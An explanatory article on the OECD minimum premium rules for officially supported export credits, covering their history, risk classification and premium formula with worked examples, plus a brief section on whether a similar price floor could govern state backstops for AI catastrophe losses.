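# OECD minimum premium rules for officially supported export credits, and whether a similar price floor could govern AI backstops

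## Why governments agreed on a minimum price for export guarantees

The OECD minimum premium rates are the lowest prices that a group of governments have agreed to charge for covering the risk that a foreign buyer of their countries' exports fails to repay a loan. The rates are part of the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits (the Arrangement), a non-binding agreement in force since 1978. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, provides its secretariat. The governments that have joined are called Participants, and the European Union counts as one.

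### Export credits, premium and interest

An export credit lets a foreign buyer take delivery of goods such as turbines now and pay for them over several years. Someone has to lend the money, and someone has to bear the risk that the buyer never repays. The buyer may default for commercial reasons, such as bankruptcy, or political ones, such as a war or a ban on sending foreign currency abroad. Private lenders and insurers find the political risks especially hard to bear. *The Geopolitics of Industrial Policy* (Matray, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons: coups and expropriations are rare and hard to predict, a single shock can hit every loan in a region at once, and a lender has little hope of redress against a foreign state.

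Most exporting countries therefore have an export credit agency (ECA) that takes on some of this risk. An ECA is either a public body or a private one acting for the government. Matray and colleagues count roughly 90 countries with an ECA, and these countries account for 92% of world exports.

An agency can help in three ways. It can guarantee or insure a commercial bank's loan, which the Arrangement calls pure cover. If the buyer defaults, the agency pays the bank, takes over the bank's claim on the buyer and tries to recover what it can. The agency can also lend directly to the buyer or refinance a bank's loan. Or the state can offer interest rate support, where a bank lends at an agreed fixed rate and the state makes up the difference when the bank's own funding costs more. Pure cover is by far the most common, with about 90% of medium- and long-term exposure in 2017–2020 in industry data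 that Matray and colleagues cite, compared with 8–9% for direct loans. These data largely leave out China, which prefers to lend directly.

Interest pays the lender for the use of its money, while premium pays whoever bears the risk of non-repayment. Under a guarantee, the bank receives the interest and the ECA receives the premium. An ECA that lends directly collects both. It may include the premium in the interest rate, but the OECD's *Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026) then requires it to report the two parts separately to the other Participants. The *Arrangement* also forbids a state to use cheap official finance to offset the premium a borrower owes. Otherwise, a government could charge the full premium and give it back through a lower interest rate.

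By convention, Participants state the minimum premium as a percentage of the loan principal, as if the borrower paid the whole premium when the loan is first drawn. A 5% premium on a $100 million loan is $5 million at the start, even if the borrower pays in instalments.

### How two governments come to underprice

Suppose turbine makers in two countries compete for an order that needs a $100 million credit. Most such loans are repaid in full and a few go badly wrong, so a state that covers many of them should expect claims (less recoveries) and running costs to average $5 million per loan, or 5%. One state charges 3% to win the order, and the other matches it. Both are now underpricing, which means charging less for cover than their expected losses and running costs over the long term. The buyer has the same reasons to prefer one turbine over the other as when both states charged 5%, so orders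 end up as before, but each state loses an average of $2 million on every order it covers.

Two states can end up undercutting each other's premiums without either being foolish. Suppose each wins ten orders a year when their premiums are equal, and a state that undercuts alone takes five orders from the other.

| | Second state charges 5% | Second state charges 3% |
|---|---|---|
| **First state charges 5%** | 10 orders each, no losses | First: 5 orders, no loss. Second: 15 orders, $30 million loss |
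| **First state charges 3%** | First: 15 orders, $30 million loss. Second: 5 orders, no loss | 10 orders each, $20 million loss each |

If its rival charges 5%, a government can cut its premium to 3% and win five extra orders at a cost of $30 million, or $6 million each. If its rival already charges 3%, the same cut wins back five orders for $20 million, or $4 million each. A government that values an order at more than $6 million, because of the jobs or because a factory would otherwise close, will therefore cut its premium whatever its rival does. If both governments do this, each ends up with the ten orders it started with, and foreign buyers gain $40 million. A government that values an order at $5 million would not cut first, but it would match a rival's cut, so a single aggressive government can draw even fairly restrained ones into cutting their premiums.

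Governments can compete through underpriced guarantees more easily than through most other subsidies. A guarantee costs the treasury nothing on the day the agency signs it, and any claims come years later under another minister. Nobody can observe the true risk either, so an agency can underprice while sincerely believing that the borrower is safe.

An agreed minimum of 5% would keep both states in the top left corner if each can find out what the other charges and no third state sells cover for less. The value of information to governments is one of three explanations that *Disciplining trade finance* (Moravcsik 1989) gives for the Arrangement's success, along with the relative power of states and the structure of their institutions.

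Governments had experience of such a contest, though mostly over interest rates. The US Export-Import Bank, the American ECA, tries to keep US exporters level with foreign rivals who have state backing. The bank's *State of Play in the OECD*, a review of the year 2003, reports that the cost of doing so "could be huge" in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The bank says the OECD rules save the US government hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It offers no calculation, and the figure covers the rules on interest, repayment and aid as well as premiums, so little can be inferred from it about the premium floor alone.

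### The gap in the 1978 rules

The first limits, which European governments and Japan agreed on in the late 1960s, covered only ship credits. Moravcsik regards that deal as a prototype for what followed. By the 1970s many people feared what BCR Publishing's *The OECD Arrangement on Guidelines for Officially Supported Export Credits* calls an "export credit war", and in 1976 a small group of OECD countries reached a "Consensus" on credit terms. Moravcsik recounts that each country issued its own declaration, because three of the European governments had no right to negotiate under the Treaty of Rome, which reserved trade policy for the European Commission. The Arrangement replaced the Consensus in April 1978, with a wider membership.

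The new rules capped repayment terms, set minimum interest rates and required the buyer to pay part of the price in cash. Participants then spent years closing the gap between the minimum interest rates and market rates. They raised the minimum in November 1981 and again in June 1982. In 1983 they introduced market-linked reference rates for currencies with low interest rates, and from September 1995 they applied that system to all countries.

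Throughout this period, governments could still set premiums as they liked. A state that could no longer lend below the minimum interest rate could instead charge almost nothing to guarantee a bank's loan, and the borrower would hardly notice the difference. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision amending the Decision of 4 April 1978* (1998) noted that the Arrangement covered the credits themselves but not the insurance, the guarantees and their premiums, "which can play a major role in distorting competition".

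In 1994, while negotiating other amendments, the Participants adopted a statement of principle that made premiums a priority. They agreed to seek ways to bring premiums closer together, endorsed pricing by risk, and accepted that premiums should cover operating costs and losses over the long term. A group of OECD experts began work on the technical questions the same year. Formal negotiations opened in the spring of 1997, and on 20 June the Participants agreed on what became known as the Knaepen Package.

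Ex-Im Bank reports that the OECD's export credit agencies, taken together, had run positive cash flows since the mid-1990s, and that this removed their main motive for agreeing on further financial rules. If the bank is right, the Participants took up premiums just as the pressure of losses was easing, and might not have done so a few years later.

### What the Knaepen Package laid down

The OECD's *Evolution of the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026) sets out the two principles behind the package. The first is that premiums should reflect risk, so that they are high enough to cover long-term operating costs and losses, a test that World Trade Organization (WTO) subsidy law also contains. The second is that the premiums different agencies charge should converge, with allowance for differences in the quality of the cover they sell.

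Requiring premiums to cover costs would achieve little if each government could decide what the costs were. An agency that wanted an order could justify a lower premium by rating the borrower's country as safer than rival agencies did. The Participants therefore adopted a common model that scored each buyer country on their payment experience with it and on its financial and economic situation. The model sorted countries into seven risk categories, and the Participants could adjust the result for political risks that the model missed. Each category had its own minimum premium.

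Convergence was also difficult because two guarantees at the same price can be different products. Insurance that pays 95% of a loss after a six-month wait is worth less to a bank than an unconditional guarantee. If both cost the same, the state offering the better product has in effect undercut the other. The package took insurance with 95% cover, including interest during the waiting period, as its standard product, with a surcharge for unconditional guarantees and a discount for weaker cover. The European Commission's text specifies that these adjustments should be calculated from the exporter's point of view, since the aim was to cancel any advantage in winning orders.

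The minimum rates covered only the risk attached to the buyer's country and its government. An agency had to charge a private company at least the minimum rate for a loan to that country's government, and it could decide whether to charge more. There were no minimum rates for buyers in high-income OECD countries, only an understanding that agencies would not undercut private lenders. Under the package, participants were also to pool their figures on premiums and claims, compare them where possible with private market prices, and adjust the minimum rates accordingly.

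The Participants agreed on the package in June 1997, wrote its main elements into the Arrangement that December, and began to apply the minimum rates on 1 April 1999. The European Commission gave that start date in July 1998, and Ex-Im Bank later confirmed it. Ex-Im Bank's *Risk Premia*, a chapter on the bank's pricing in 2003, instead dates the OECD's adoption of the package to 1999. Until the rates took effect, Participants promised their best efforts not to charge less than the new rates except to match a competitor. Any older price they had quoted lapsed by the end of June 1999. Korea, which had joined only in 1997, had longer to adapt. It had to charge at least 40% of the minimum from April 1999, then 60% and 80% in the following two years, and the full rate from April 2002.

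### Later changes to the minimum rates

The package worked best for loans to governments, where it set a price. Ex-Im Bank found that in 2003 most agencies of the G7 countries charged the minimum or slightly more for these loans. For other borrowers, the agencies' average surcharges above the minimum ranged from 5% to 121% in Mexico and from 1% to 119% in Turkey. Some of that spread may reflect different borrowers, but the agencies also calculated surcharges differently. Several European agencies added a fixed surcharge for each type of borrower, whereas Ex-Im Bank judged each borrower's ability to pay.

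Participants have since extended the floor twice and lowered it once. In 2010 they agreed on common pricing for the risk of the individual borrower, which entered the text in September 2011. Croall (2011), in *What next?*, explained it to company treasurers as a graduated scale of minimum rates for corporate and bank risk. In November 2016 Participants agreed on minimum premiums for borrowers in rich countries, guided by private lenders' prices, and added them to the text in February 2017. A change in July 2023 reduced the minimum for borrowers rated BB+ or worse (below investment grade) when the horizon of risk exceeds ten years. That horizon is half the period over which the loan is paid out plus the whole repayment period. Matray and colleagues see the 2023 reforms as loosening discipline to compete with the terms offered by China, which is not a Participant.

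### Who takes part, and which credits the rules cover

The OECD lists eleven Participants today: the United States and Canada, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye, and in Asia and the Pacific Japan, Korea, Australia and New Zealand. Türkiye joined in 2018, and the United Kingdom rejoined in its own right in June 2021 after leaving the European Union. The Participants may invite other countries, inside or outside the OECD, and any Participant may leave on 180 days' notice. They describe the Arrangement as a gentlemen's agreement, and it is not a formal act of the OECD.

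The rules apply to official support for exports of goods and services, including financial leases, with a repayment term of two years or more. The Arrangement therefore sets no minimum premium for guaranteeing an eighteen-month credit. It also excludes military equipment and agricultural commodities. Moravcsik attributes these exclusions to the fact that the US departments of defense and agriculture ran those credits. Civil aircraft and ships have separate annexes. Within this scope, the minimum premium applies to direct loans as well as guarantees, so an ECA cannot avoid it by making the loan itself.

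### A similar floor for AI backstops?

Governments may soon face a related pricing problem with artificial intelligence. An AI backstop is a state promise to pay losses from an AI catastrophe above what developers and private insurers can pay. The promise can be explicit, or it can be implied, when everyone expects the government to step in although no law requires it to. Developers pay nothing for an implied backstop. A government that wanted to charge them might fear that they would move abroad or fall behind competitors whose governments charged less, and other governments would have the same fear. They would be competing over AI companies as governments compete over orders in the turbine example, which raises the question of whether they could agree on a minimum price here too.

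The obvious obstacle to a similar floor for AI backstops is setting a figure like the 5%, because export credit agencies have decades of defaults to learn from and no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. This obstacle would be less serious if export credit prices depend more on the Participants' agreement to classify risks in the same way than on past losses.

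## Classifying the country and the borrower

To price a guarantee, an agency looks up the country risk category of the borrower's country, from 0 for negligible risk to 7 for the highest, and chooses a buyer risk category for the borrower. The Participants classify countries together, so every agency uses the same country category. But each agency makes its own rating of the borrower, and one that badly wants an order has some room to rate the borrower generously.

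### What country risk covers

Country risk is the risk that a country will not service its debts abroad. Article 22 of the OECD text lists five elements:

- The borrower's government, or the body through which repayments pass, declares a general halt to repayments.
- Political events, economic difficulties or new laws outside the agency's own country prevent or delay the transfer of money that the borrower has already paid.
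- The borrower's country passes a law under which payment in local currency settles the debt, even if that currency has since fallen and the sum no longer covers what the borrower owes.
- A foreign government takes some other step that prevents repayment.
- War, expropriation, revolution, riot, natural disaster or a nuclear accident strikes outside the agency's own country.

Any of these can stop a healthy company from repaying a loan. A profitable brewer with plenty of local currency will still default on a dollar loan if its central bank stops selling dollars. That default falls under country risk, whereas the brewer's bankruptcy would fall under buyer risk.

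### How the experts choose a category

A group of country risk experts from the Participants' own export credit agencies decides the categories, and the OECD handles only the administration. According to the OECD's *Country risk classification*, the group meets several times a year and reviews every country at least once a year, or sooner if something fundamental changes.

The experts start from the Country Risk Assessment Model, which the Participants adopted with the Knaepen Package and which the Belgian agency, Credendo, runs for them. The model uses flexible weights to combine scores for payment experience, the country's financial situation and its economic situation. According to Mondaq, the financial and economic scores are based mainly on IMF data.

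Toft and della Faille (2025), in *Country risk ratings in an age of geopolitical upheaval and climate change*, write that the aim is to estimate the probability of default over the medium to long term. Toft works on country risk at the Danish agency and della Faille at the Belgian one. In the short run, they write, a country's ability to pay depends mostly on its foreign-currency reserves and its export earnings relative to its debt payments. But export credits can run for 10 to 15 years, and over that time the diversity of the economy, fiscal discipline, political stability and the quality of institutions matter more.

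The experts then discuss each country, adjust the model's result where they think it misses something, and have the final say.

Over time the experts' decisions drifted away from the model's results. According to *OECD updates country risk assessment model*, an article from the Swedish agency EKN, specialists from the Belgian, Danish, Italian and Swedish agencies reworked the model in response. They added many new criteria, gave more weight to governance, institutions and the consequences of climate change, and checked the results against several decades of defaults. The experts were due to use the new version for the first time in January 2024. EKN's analyst on the project hoped it would flag trouble earlier, while della Faille did not expect the categories to change much. Both helped build the model, and neither gives figures for how much better it predicts defaults. A narrower gap between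 the model and the experts would be little evidence of better predictions, since both could be wrong about the same country.

Past losses matter a good deal to the country categories. The agencies' own payment record is one of the model's three inputs, and its builders test the whole model against historical defaults. This makes it harder to argue that governments could set a floor for AI backstops by agreement alone. But the experts can overrule the model, so each category also depends on their collective judgement.

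Outsiders cannot check that judgement, because the experts publish the categories but keep their discussions confidential. The OECD describes the meetings as purely technical and free of political considerations. The incentives to classify countries accurately are at least fairly good, because a milder category lowers the minimum premium for every Participant. An agency that argues for one therefore gains no advantage over its rivals unless its exporters sell more in that country than theirs do.

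### The categories in late 2026

*Country Risk Classifications* (2026), from the Croatian agency HBOR, is valid from 23 October 2026 and lists China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia in category 2 and India, Indonesia and Mexico in category 3. Brazil and South Africa are in category 4, Türkiye is in 5, and Egypt and Nigeria are in 6. Category 7 includes Argentina, Kenya, Pakistan and Ukraine.

Nearly 60 of the 140 or so countries that the experts classify are in category 7, and they range from Kenya to North Korea. Agencies should in principle charge more than the minimum for the riskiest of them, but each agency decides how much more. At the safe end of the scale, the OECD's *Country Risk Classifications of the Participants to the Arrangement* (2024) lists only Singapore in category 0 and no country in category 1, as of 28 June 2024.

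The experts do not classify high-income OECD and euro area countries, where private lenders' prices set the minimum premium. They may also skip countries that seldom receive export credits, and each Participant can then use whatever category it thinks appropriate. Belize had no official category in June 2024. *Country categories* (2026), from Export Credit Guarantees of the Federal Republic of Germany, puts it in category 7, while HBOR puts it in category 1 alongside the United States. HBOR's figure looks like a default for countries without an official category, and few credits go to such countries.

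Changes usually come a few at a time. In February 2026 the Austrian agency, OeKB (2026), reported that Armenia, Moldova and Oman had each moved to the next safer category. Once the OECD secretariat announces a change, Participants have five working days before they must charge at least the minimum for the new category. Guyana's move from category 5 to 4 took effect on 16 October 2026, and HBOR's new list followed five working days later.

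Guyana's finance ministry attributed the country's better credit risk rating to economic growth and falling debt. The ministry's figures, reported in Ignite News' *Guyana’s better credit risk rating could cut some borrowing costs* (2026), show average growth of 37.3% a year from 2020 to 2025, largely from offshore oil, and a fall in public debt from 47.4% to 28.6% of GDP. These may not have been the experts' reasons.

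Senegal moved the other way, from category 5 in June 2024 to category 7 in October 2025. The Slovak agency, Eximbanka, attributes the last downgrade to the discovery that public debt was much higher than expected and that official figures had understated deficits by up to 7% of GDP. A model that relies on official statistics will underestimate such a country's risk until someone finds the error.

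### How buyer categories line up with credit ratings

The buyer category shows how a borrower compares with its own country's government. Finance ministries and central banks are in SOV. Companies and public bodies that are as safe as the government are in CC0, which has the same minimum premium. Below that, the scale runs from CC1 (very good credit quality) to CC5 (weak credit quality).

The Participants have matched these categories to the grades that private credit rating agencies use, which run from AAA for the safest borrowers through AA, A, BBB, BB and B to worse. EXIM, the US agency, publishes a version of the grid that also gives a rating for SOV and CC0:

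| Country category | SOV/CC0 | CC1 | CC2 | CC3 | CC4 | CC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | AAA | AA- or better | A+ to A- | BBB+ to BBB- | BB+ to BB | BB- or worse |
| **2** | A+ | A+ to A- | BBB+ to BBB- | BB+ to BB | BB- | B+ or worse |
| **3** | BBB+ | BBB+ to BBB- | BB+ to BB | BB- | B+ | B or worse |
| **4** | BB+ | BB+ to BB | BB- | B+ | B | B- or worse |
| **5** | BB- | BB- | B+ | B | B- or worse | – |
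| **6** | B+ | B+ | B | B- or worse | – | – |
| **7** | B | B | B- or worse | – | – | – |

A company rated BB+ belongs in CC3 if its country is in category 2, in CC2 if the country is in category 3, and in CC1 if the country is in category 4. The company's category changes for the same rating because the country part of the premium rises with the country category and already covers more of the risk. In category 7, even the government corresponds to a rating of only B, which leaves just two steps below it.

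CC5, the lowest borrower class, covers every company rated B+ or worse in a category 2 country, so a firm close to default has the same minimum premium as one that is merely weak. Croall, who worked on pricing at the UK's export credit agency, wrote in 2011 that the agency would have preferred finer distinctions among riskier borrowers, but that all sides had to compromise.

To choose a category, an agency works out the borrower's senior unsecured rating, which reflects the risk on ordinary debt without collateral. The agency may include collateral in the rating for loans of up to SDR 5 million (Special Drawing Rights, the IMF's unit of account) and for project finance, which is repaid from the project's own earnings. If it does, it may not also claim a separate discount for that collateral.

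Annex IX describes each category in words, covering the borrower's cash generation, liquidity, debt, business position, management and openness about its finances. The descriptions overlap, so a company with "moderate" leverage fits both CC3 (moderately low to moderate) and CC4 (moderate to moderately high). CC0 also requires a political judgement, because state monopolies in sectors such as power or oil, and very important banks, can qualify if the government would probably rescue them.

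### Borrowers safer than their own government

An export credit agency may occasionally put a company in SOV+, a category above its government, where the minimum premium is 10% lower than the government's. A company can qualify if an accredited rating agency gives it a better foreign-currency rating than it gives the government. Under Annex IX, the category is meant for companies that could keep paying while their government defaulted, for example because they earn dollars, hold cash abroad or have a foreign owner who would support them. The annex normally excludes public utilities, local banks and firms that sell mainly at home in local currency.

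A company can also qualify if the Participants have identified its government as a significantly worse risk than the country as a whole. They publish a list of these governments and review it at least once a year. In June 2024 it had 17 governments, including those of Côte d'Ivoire, Cameroon, Panama and El Salvador. All 17 countries either share a currency with their neighbours or use the US dollar, which probably explains much of the gap between government risk and country risk. A government that does not control its own currency can still run out of money, but it is less able to stop a solvent company from paying its debts abroad.

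### Using a guarantor's rating

Sometimes a bank or parent company promises to repay the loan if the borrower does not. An agency may then use the guarantor's country and buyer categories in place of the borrower's. If a Saudi company guarantees a loan to an Egyptian one, the country category can drop from 6 to 2. The agency must take both categories from the same party, so it cannot combine a borrower's safer country with a guarantor's better credit.

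The guarantee must cover principal and interest for the whole life of the loan. It must also be irrevocable, unconditional, payable on demand and enforceable in the guarantor's country. The guarantor must be creditworthy enough for a debt of that size. If the guarantee covers only part of the debt, the agency may use the guarantor's categories for that part and must use the borrower's for the rest.

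When a parent guarantees its subsidiary, or the reverse, the two may fail together. The agency must therefore judge whether the guarantor is legally and financially independent and could pay, whether events in the borrower's country could also harm the guarantor, and whether the head office would regard itself as liable. An agency that uses a guarantor from another country must also notify the other Participants beforehand.

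### When agencies disagree about a borrower

An ECA does not have to follow a company's published credit rating. Germany analyses and rates each borrower anew for every transaction, using outside ratings only as a reference, according to *Calculation of premiums* (Export Credit Guarantees of the Federal Republic of Germany, 2023). Two agencies competing for the same order can therefore put the same company in different categories.

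Under Article 24 f), competing agencies are to seek a common classification. If they fail to agree, the agency with the harsher rating may adopt the milder one. It can keep its own rating, but its minimum premium will then be higher and its exporter may lose the order. The agency with the milder rating has little reason to change it.

This pulls prices down even when every agency is honest. Suppose a company belongs in CC3, and each agency has a 60% chance of rating it correctly, a 20% chance of rating it one category too mildly and a 20% chance of rating it one category too harshly. A single agency would set the minimum too low 20% of the time. If three agencies rate the company independently and all adopt the mildest rating, the minimum is too low whenever at least one of them was too mild, which happens about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³).

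The rule weakens the motive for deliberate leniency, because an agency that inflates a rating to win an order knows that its rivals may copy the rating. But when they do, no agency wins extra orders and all of them charge less, as in the turbine example.

Article 24 e) restrains this by requiring an ECA to notify the other Participants in advance if it charges a company or other non-sovereign borrower less than the CC1 minimum, which means it has used CC0 or SOV+. The ECA must also give advance notice if it rates such a borrower more favourably than any accredited rating agency does. The other Participants can then question the rating before the ECA commits itself, but they have no veto.

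Neither requirement applies to a company that has no accredited rating and that an agency places in CC1 or below. If an agency put such a company in CC2 when CC3 was more accurate, Article 24 e) would not require it to warn anyone. That one step would cut the minimum premium by about $530,000 on standard insurance for a $100 million loan with a 5.5-year horizon of risk in a category 3 country.

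## Calculating the minimum premium

Once an agency has both risk categories and the length of the loan, it can calculate the minimum premium. Agencies often charge that minimum. UKEF, the British export credit agency, charges the OECD minimum on the vast majority of its medium- and long-term deals, although it never charges less than its own estimate of the risk.

The formula for country categories 1 to 7 is in Annex VI of the January 2026 text. Article 21 b) mistakenly refers to Annex VII, which covers market prices for borrowers in rich countries.

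### The formula

MPR = { [(a × HOR + b) × max(PCC, PCP) ÷ 0.95] × (1 − LCF) + [c × HOR × PCC ÷ 0.95] × (1 − CEF) } × QPF × PCF × BTSF × (1 − min(TERM, 0.15))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for plain insurance with 95% cover |
|---|---|---|
| HOR | Horizon of risk: half the disbursement period plus the whole repayment period, in years | depends on the loan |
| a, b | Country coefficients: a charge per year and a fixed charge | see the next table |
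| c | Buyer coefficient: a charge per year for the borrower's own risk | see the next table |
| PCP, PCC | Share of a loss that the agency pays if the cause is political (PCP) or commercial (PCC) | 0.95 |
| LCF | Reduction for a loan in the borrower's own currency | 0 |
| CEF | Reduction for security from the borrower | 0 |
| QPF | Adjustment for the quality of the product | 1 |
| PCF | Surcharge for cover above 95% | 1 |
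| BTSF | Discount for borrowers safer than their government | 1 (0.9 for SOV+) |
| TERM | Reduction for long loans to weaker borrowers | 0 up to ten years |

In the formula, a and b set the price of country risk, and c sets the price of the borrower's own risk. For plain insurance with 95% cover and a horizon of up to ten years, the other factors have no effect, so the minimum premium is (a + c) × HOR + b.

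Some agencies cover different shares of political and commercial losses. An agency that covers 95% of political losses and 85% of commercial losses charges the full country part of the premium and 85/95 of the buyer part. If it covers only political losses, it charges no buyer part, so the premium for a company is the same as for its government. EXIM takes a further 10% off the premium for political-only cover, while Export Credit Guarantees of the Federal Republic of Germany charges the full government rate when it insures sales to subsidiaries against political risks alone.

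### The coefficients and where they came from

The buyer coefficient c is 0 for SOV+, SOV and CC0 in every country category, so the table gives it only for CC1 to CC5.

| Country category | a | b | c for CC1 | c for CC2 | c for CC3 | c for CC4 | c for CC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.090 | 0.350 | 0.110 | 0.200 | 0.270 | 0.405 | 0.630 |
| **2** | 0.200 | 0.350 | 0.120 | 0.212 | 0.320 | 0.459 | 0.675 |
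| **3** | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.110 | 0.223 | 0.320 | 0.495 | 0.720 |
| **4** | 0.550 | 0.350 | 0.100 | 0.234 | 0.350 | 0.540 | 0.810 |
| **5** | 0.740 | 0.750 | 0.100 | 0.246 | 0.380 | 0.621 | – |
| **6** | 0.900 | 1.200 | 0.100 | 0.258 | 0.480 | – | – |
| **7** | 1.100 | 1.800 | 0.125 | 0.271 | – | – | – |

In category 5, a government pays a fixed 0.75% of the principal plus 0.74% for each year of the horizon. During repayment it owes about half the loan on average, so the 0.74% comes to roughly 1.5% a year on the outstanding debt. With a ten-year horizon, a government in category 7 pays about ten times as much as one in category 1.

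The Participants bargained over these coefficients, although they look like the product of a statistical model. In 2014 OECD statisticians considered using the minimum rates to measure how generous aid loans were. OECD's *Possible use of risk premiums for assessing the concessionality of loans* (2014) reports that the organisation's export credit staff advised against it, saying that the rates had "no meaning other than that they were the levels negotiated" and no link to the market or to any other empirical basis. The staff were arguing against one particular use and may have put the point strongly, but they help run the system and had no obvious motive to belittle it.

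The rates have also changed very little. Today's coefficients give every new minimum rate that Croall published in 2011, when the scale for governments fell by up to 10%.

Governments have kept a price floor for export credits for decades without deriving its level from data. They had data for ranking the risks, but they bargained over how much to charge for each rank. Governments that wanted a floor for AI cover would have to negotiate the ranking as well as the price.

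### One deal, four prices

Suppose a borrower in a category 5 country takes a $100 million loan, paid out over two years and repaid over ten in equal half-yearly instalments. The horizon of risk is 1 + 10 = 11 years. Because this is one year over ten, the term adjustment reduces the premium by 1.8%, shown as the factor of 0.982 below.

| Borrower and cover | Calculation | Minimum premium |
|---|---|---|
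| Government, standard insurance, 95% cover | (0.74 × 11 + 0.75) × 0.982 | 8.73% |
| Company rated B (CC3), same cover | (8.89 + 0.380 × 11) × 0.982 | 12.83% |
| Same company placed in CC2, same cover | (8.89 + 0.246 × 11) × 0.982 | 11.39% |
| Government, guarantee, 100% cover | (8.89 ÷ 0.95) × 1.0175 × 1.03657 × 0.982 | 9.69% |

About two thirds of the company's premium covers country risk, and the other third covers the company's own credit risk. A better rating for the company reduces only that third, but moving up one category still saves it about $1.45 million, which could easily decide a close contest between two exporters.

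### Why better cover costs more

The guarantee costs the government almost a full percentage point more than the insurance. Part of the difference is simply that the agency would pay 100% of a loss instead of 95%, which raises the premium by 5.3%. The rest comes from two surcharges that increase with country risk:

| Country category | QPF, below standard | QPF, above standard | PCF at 100% cover |
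|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.9965 | 1.0035 | 1.00000 |
| **2** | 0.9935 | 1.0065 | 1.00337 |
| **3** | 0.9850 | 1.0150 | 1.00489 |
| **4** | 0.9825 | 1.0175 | 1.01639 |
| **5** | 0.9825 | 1.0175 | 1.03657 |
| **6** | 0.9800 | 1.0200 | 1.05878 |
| **7** | 0.9800 | 1.0200 | 1.08598 |

Standard products have a QPF of 1. Guarantees count as above standard, and insurance counts as below standard if it excludes interest during the claims waiting period or charges extra for covering it. PCF is 1 for cover of up to 95%, then rises linearly to the figure in the table at 100% cover, so 97.5% cover carries half the full surcharge.

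Altogether, a full guarantee costs 5.6% more than standard insurance in category 1, 11.0% more in category 5 and 16.6% more in category 7. Article 25 of the OECD text keeps the original package's aim of cancelling the advantage that an exporter gains from better cover, regardless of what that cover costs the agency. If a full guarantee also cost 8.73%, the bank could lend more cheaply because it would bear none of the risk, and states would compete by improving their cover instead of cutting its price. The surcharges are larger in riskier countries, presumably because a bank lending there would pay more to shed the last 5% of the risk.

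A direct loan counts as a standard product, so an agency that lends the $100 million itself could charge the government 9.53% instead of 9.69%, a saving of about $167,000. EXIM does not offer this lower premium. It prices its direct loans like guarantees so as not to favour one over the other.

A product's name is a poor guide to its class. Germany prices its "supplier credit guarantee" as below-standard insurance. The published price for a CC3 company in category 3 is 0.6600 × HOR + 0.3448, which is the OECD formula multiplied by 0.985, the factor for that class.

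### Reductions for security

A borrower can lower the buyer part of its premium by offering security. The formula expresses this as a credit enhancement factor (CEF), and Annex X sets the most that each kind of security can contribute:

- 0.25 for movable assets that a lender can seize and resell fairly easily, such as locomotives or construction machinery.
- 0.15 for fixed assets, such as a turbine built into a plant.
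- 0.10 for the right to collect what the borrower's customers owe it.
- Up to 0.10 for cash that the borrower deposits in advance with an independent party. The factor equals the deposit as a share of the loan.

An agency may not combine movable and fixed assets in one deal, and the total may not exceed 0.35. Offering security does not lower the premium for governments, because their premium has no buyer part to reduce. Project finance and loans of up to SDR 5 million also get no reduction, whether or not the agency has counted the collateral in the borrower's rating.

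These are maximum discounts, and an agency should give less when the security is weak. Germany gives a discount for collateral only if the collateral is enforceable under local law. If it later proves unenforceable, the policyholder must repay the discount.

For the CC3 company, the largest possible reduction lowers the premium from 12.83% to 11.40%. That saves $1.44 million, almost exactly as much as placing the company in CC2. An agency must notify the other Participants before giving any security discount, but it can place a company without an accredited rating in CC2 without telling anyone. An agency under pressure to cut its price can therefore do so more easily by choosing CC2 than by asking for collateral.

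### Reductions for country risk

Lending in the borrower's own currency removes the danger that its central bank will stop selling dollars. The agency may therefore take up to 20% off the country part of the premium, which lowers the minimum for the worked deal to 6.98% for the government and 11.09% for the CC3 company. To give this discount, the agency must also owe any claim in the local currency, which must be convertible and belong to a sound economy. A borrower that earns its income in another currency gains little, because it takes on exchange rate risk.

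The original rules, in the European Commission's text of 1998, allowed a larger discount, of up to half the minimum premium, when cover excluded the risk of blocked transfers. The present, lower limit seems to better reflect how much risk a local-currency loan removes, since war, expropriation and natural disasters can still prevent repayment.

Another technique suits borrowers that earn foreign currency, such as mines. Their foreign customers pay directly into an account at a first-class bank in a rich country, and the borrower can draw on the account only after making the payments due on the loan. The account must always hold at least six months of those payments. The agency may then treat the country as one category safer, unless it is already in category 1, but may not also give a discount for security.

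This helps a weak company less, because a higher charge for its own risk offsets part of the saving on country risk. A company rated B is in CC3 in a category 5 country but in CC4 in a category 4 country. Its minimum therefore falls from 12.83% to 12.12%, half the saving available from security. An agency that moved the country to category 4 but left the company in CC3 would arrive at 10.07%, the minimum for a company rated B+.

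### The 2023 reduction for long loans

Apart from the fixed charge, the premium in the basic formula doubles when the horizon doubles. Expected losses rise more slowly, because a loan that has defaulted cannot default again and because a loss in fifteen years is worth less in today's money than the same loss next year. The OECD's export credit staff warned in 2014 that the rates, which were designed for loans of no more than 12 years, were extremely unsuitable for long loans and high risks.

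The problem became more pressing when Participants agreed to allow longer loans. OECD's *Agreement to expand export credit support for climate friendly and green projects* (2023) announced maximum repayment terms of 15 years for most projects and 22 years for climate-friendly ones. The longer terms came with a premium reduction of 1.8% for each year of the horizon beyond ten, capped at 15%, which it reaches at about 18 years and four months.

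For a category 5 government with standard insurance and 95% cover, the effect is as follows:

| Horizon of risk | Without the reduction | With the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8.15% | 8.15% |
| 11 years | 8.89% | 8.73% |
| 15 years | 11.85% | 10.78% |
| 18 years | 14.07% | 12.04% |
| 20 years | 15.55% | 13.22% |
| 23 years | 17.77% | 15.10% |

The result is still a rough fit. The tenth year adds 0.74 points to the premium, the eighteenth adds 0.39 and the twentieth adds 0.63. The twentieth year adds more than the eighteenth only because the reduction has reached its limit by then, which has nothing to do with default risk.

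OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) limits the reduction to borrowers in a buyer category equivalent to BB+ or worse, in country categories 1 to 7. A company rated BBB in a category 3 country therefore pays the full rate however long its loan is. Under Annex VI, governments qualify in categories 5 to 7, which implies that those in category 4 do not. If so, with a 20-year horizon, the minimum premium is 11.35% for both a category 4 government and a CC1 company in the same country, although the company is the greater risk.

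### Paying later or borrowing the premium

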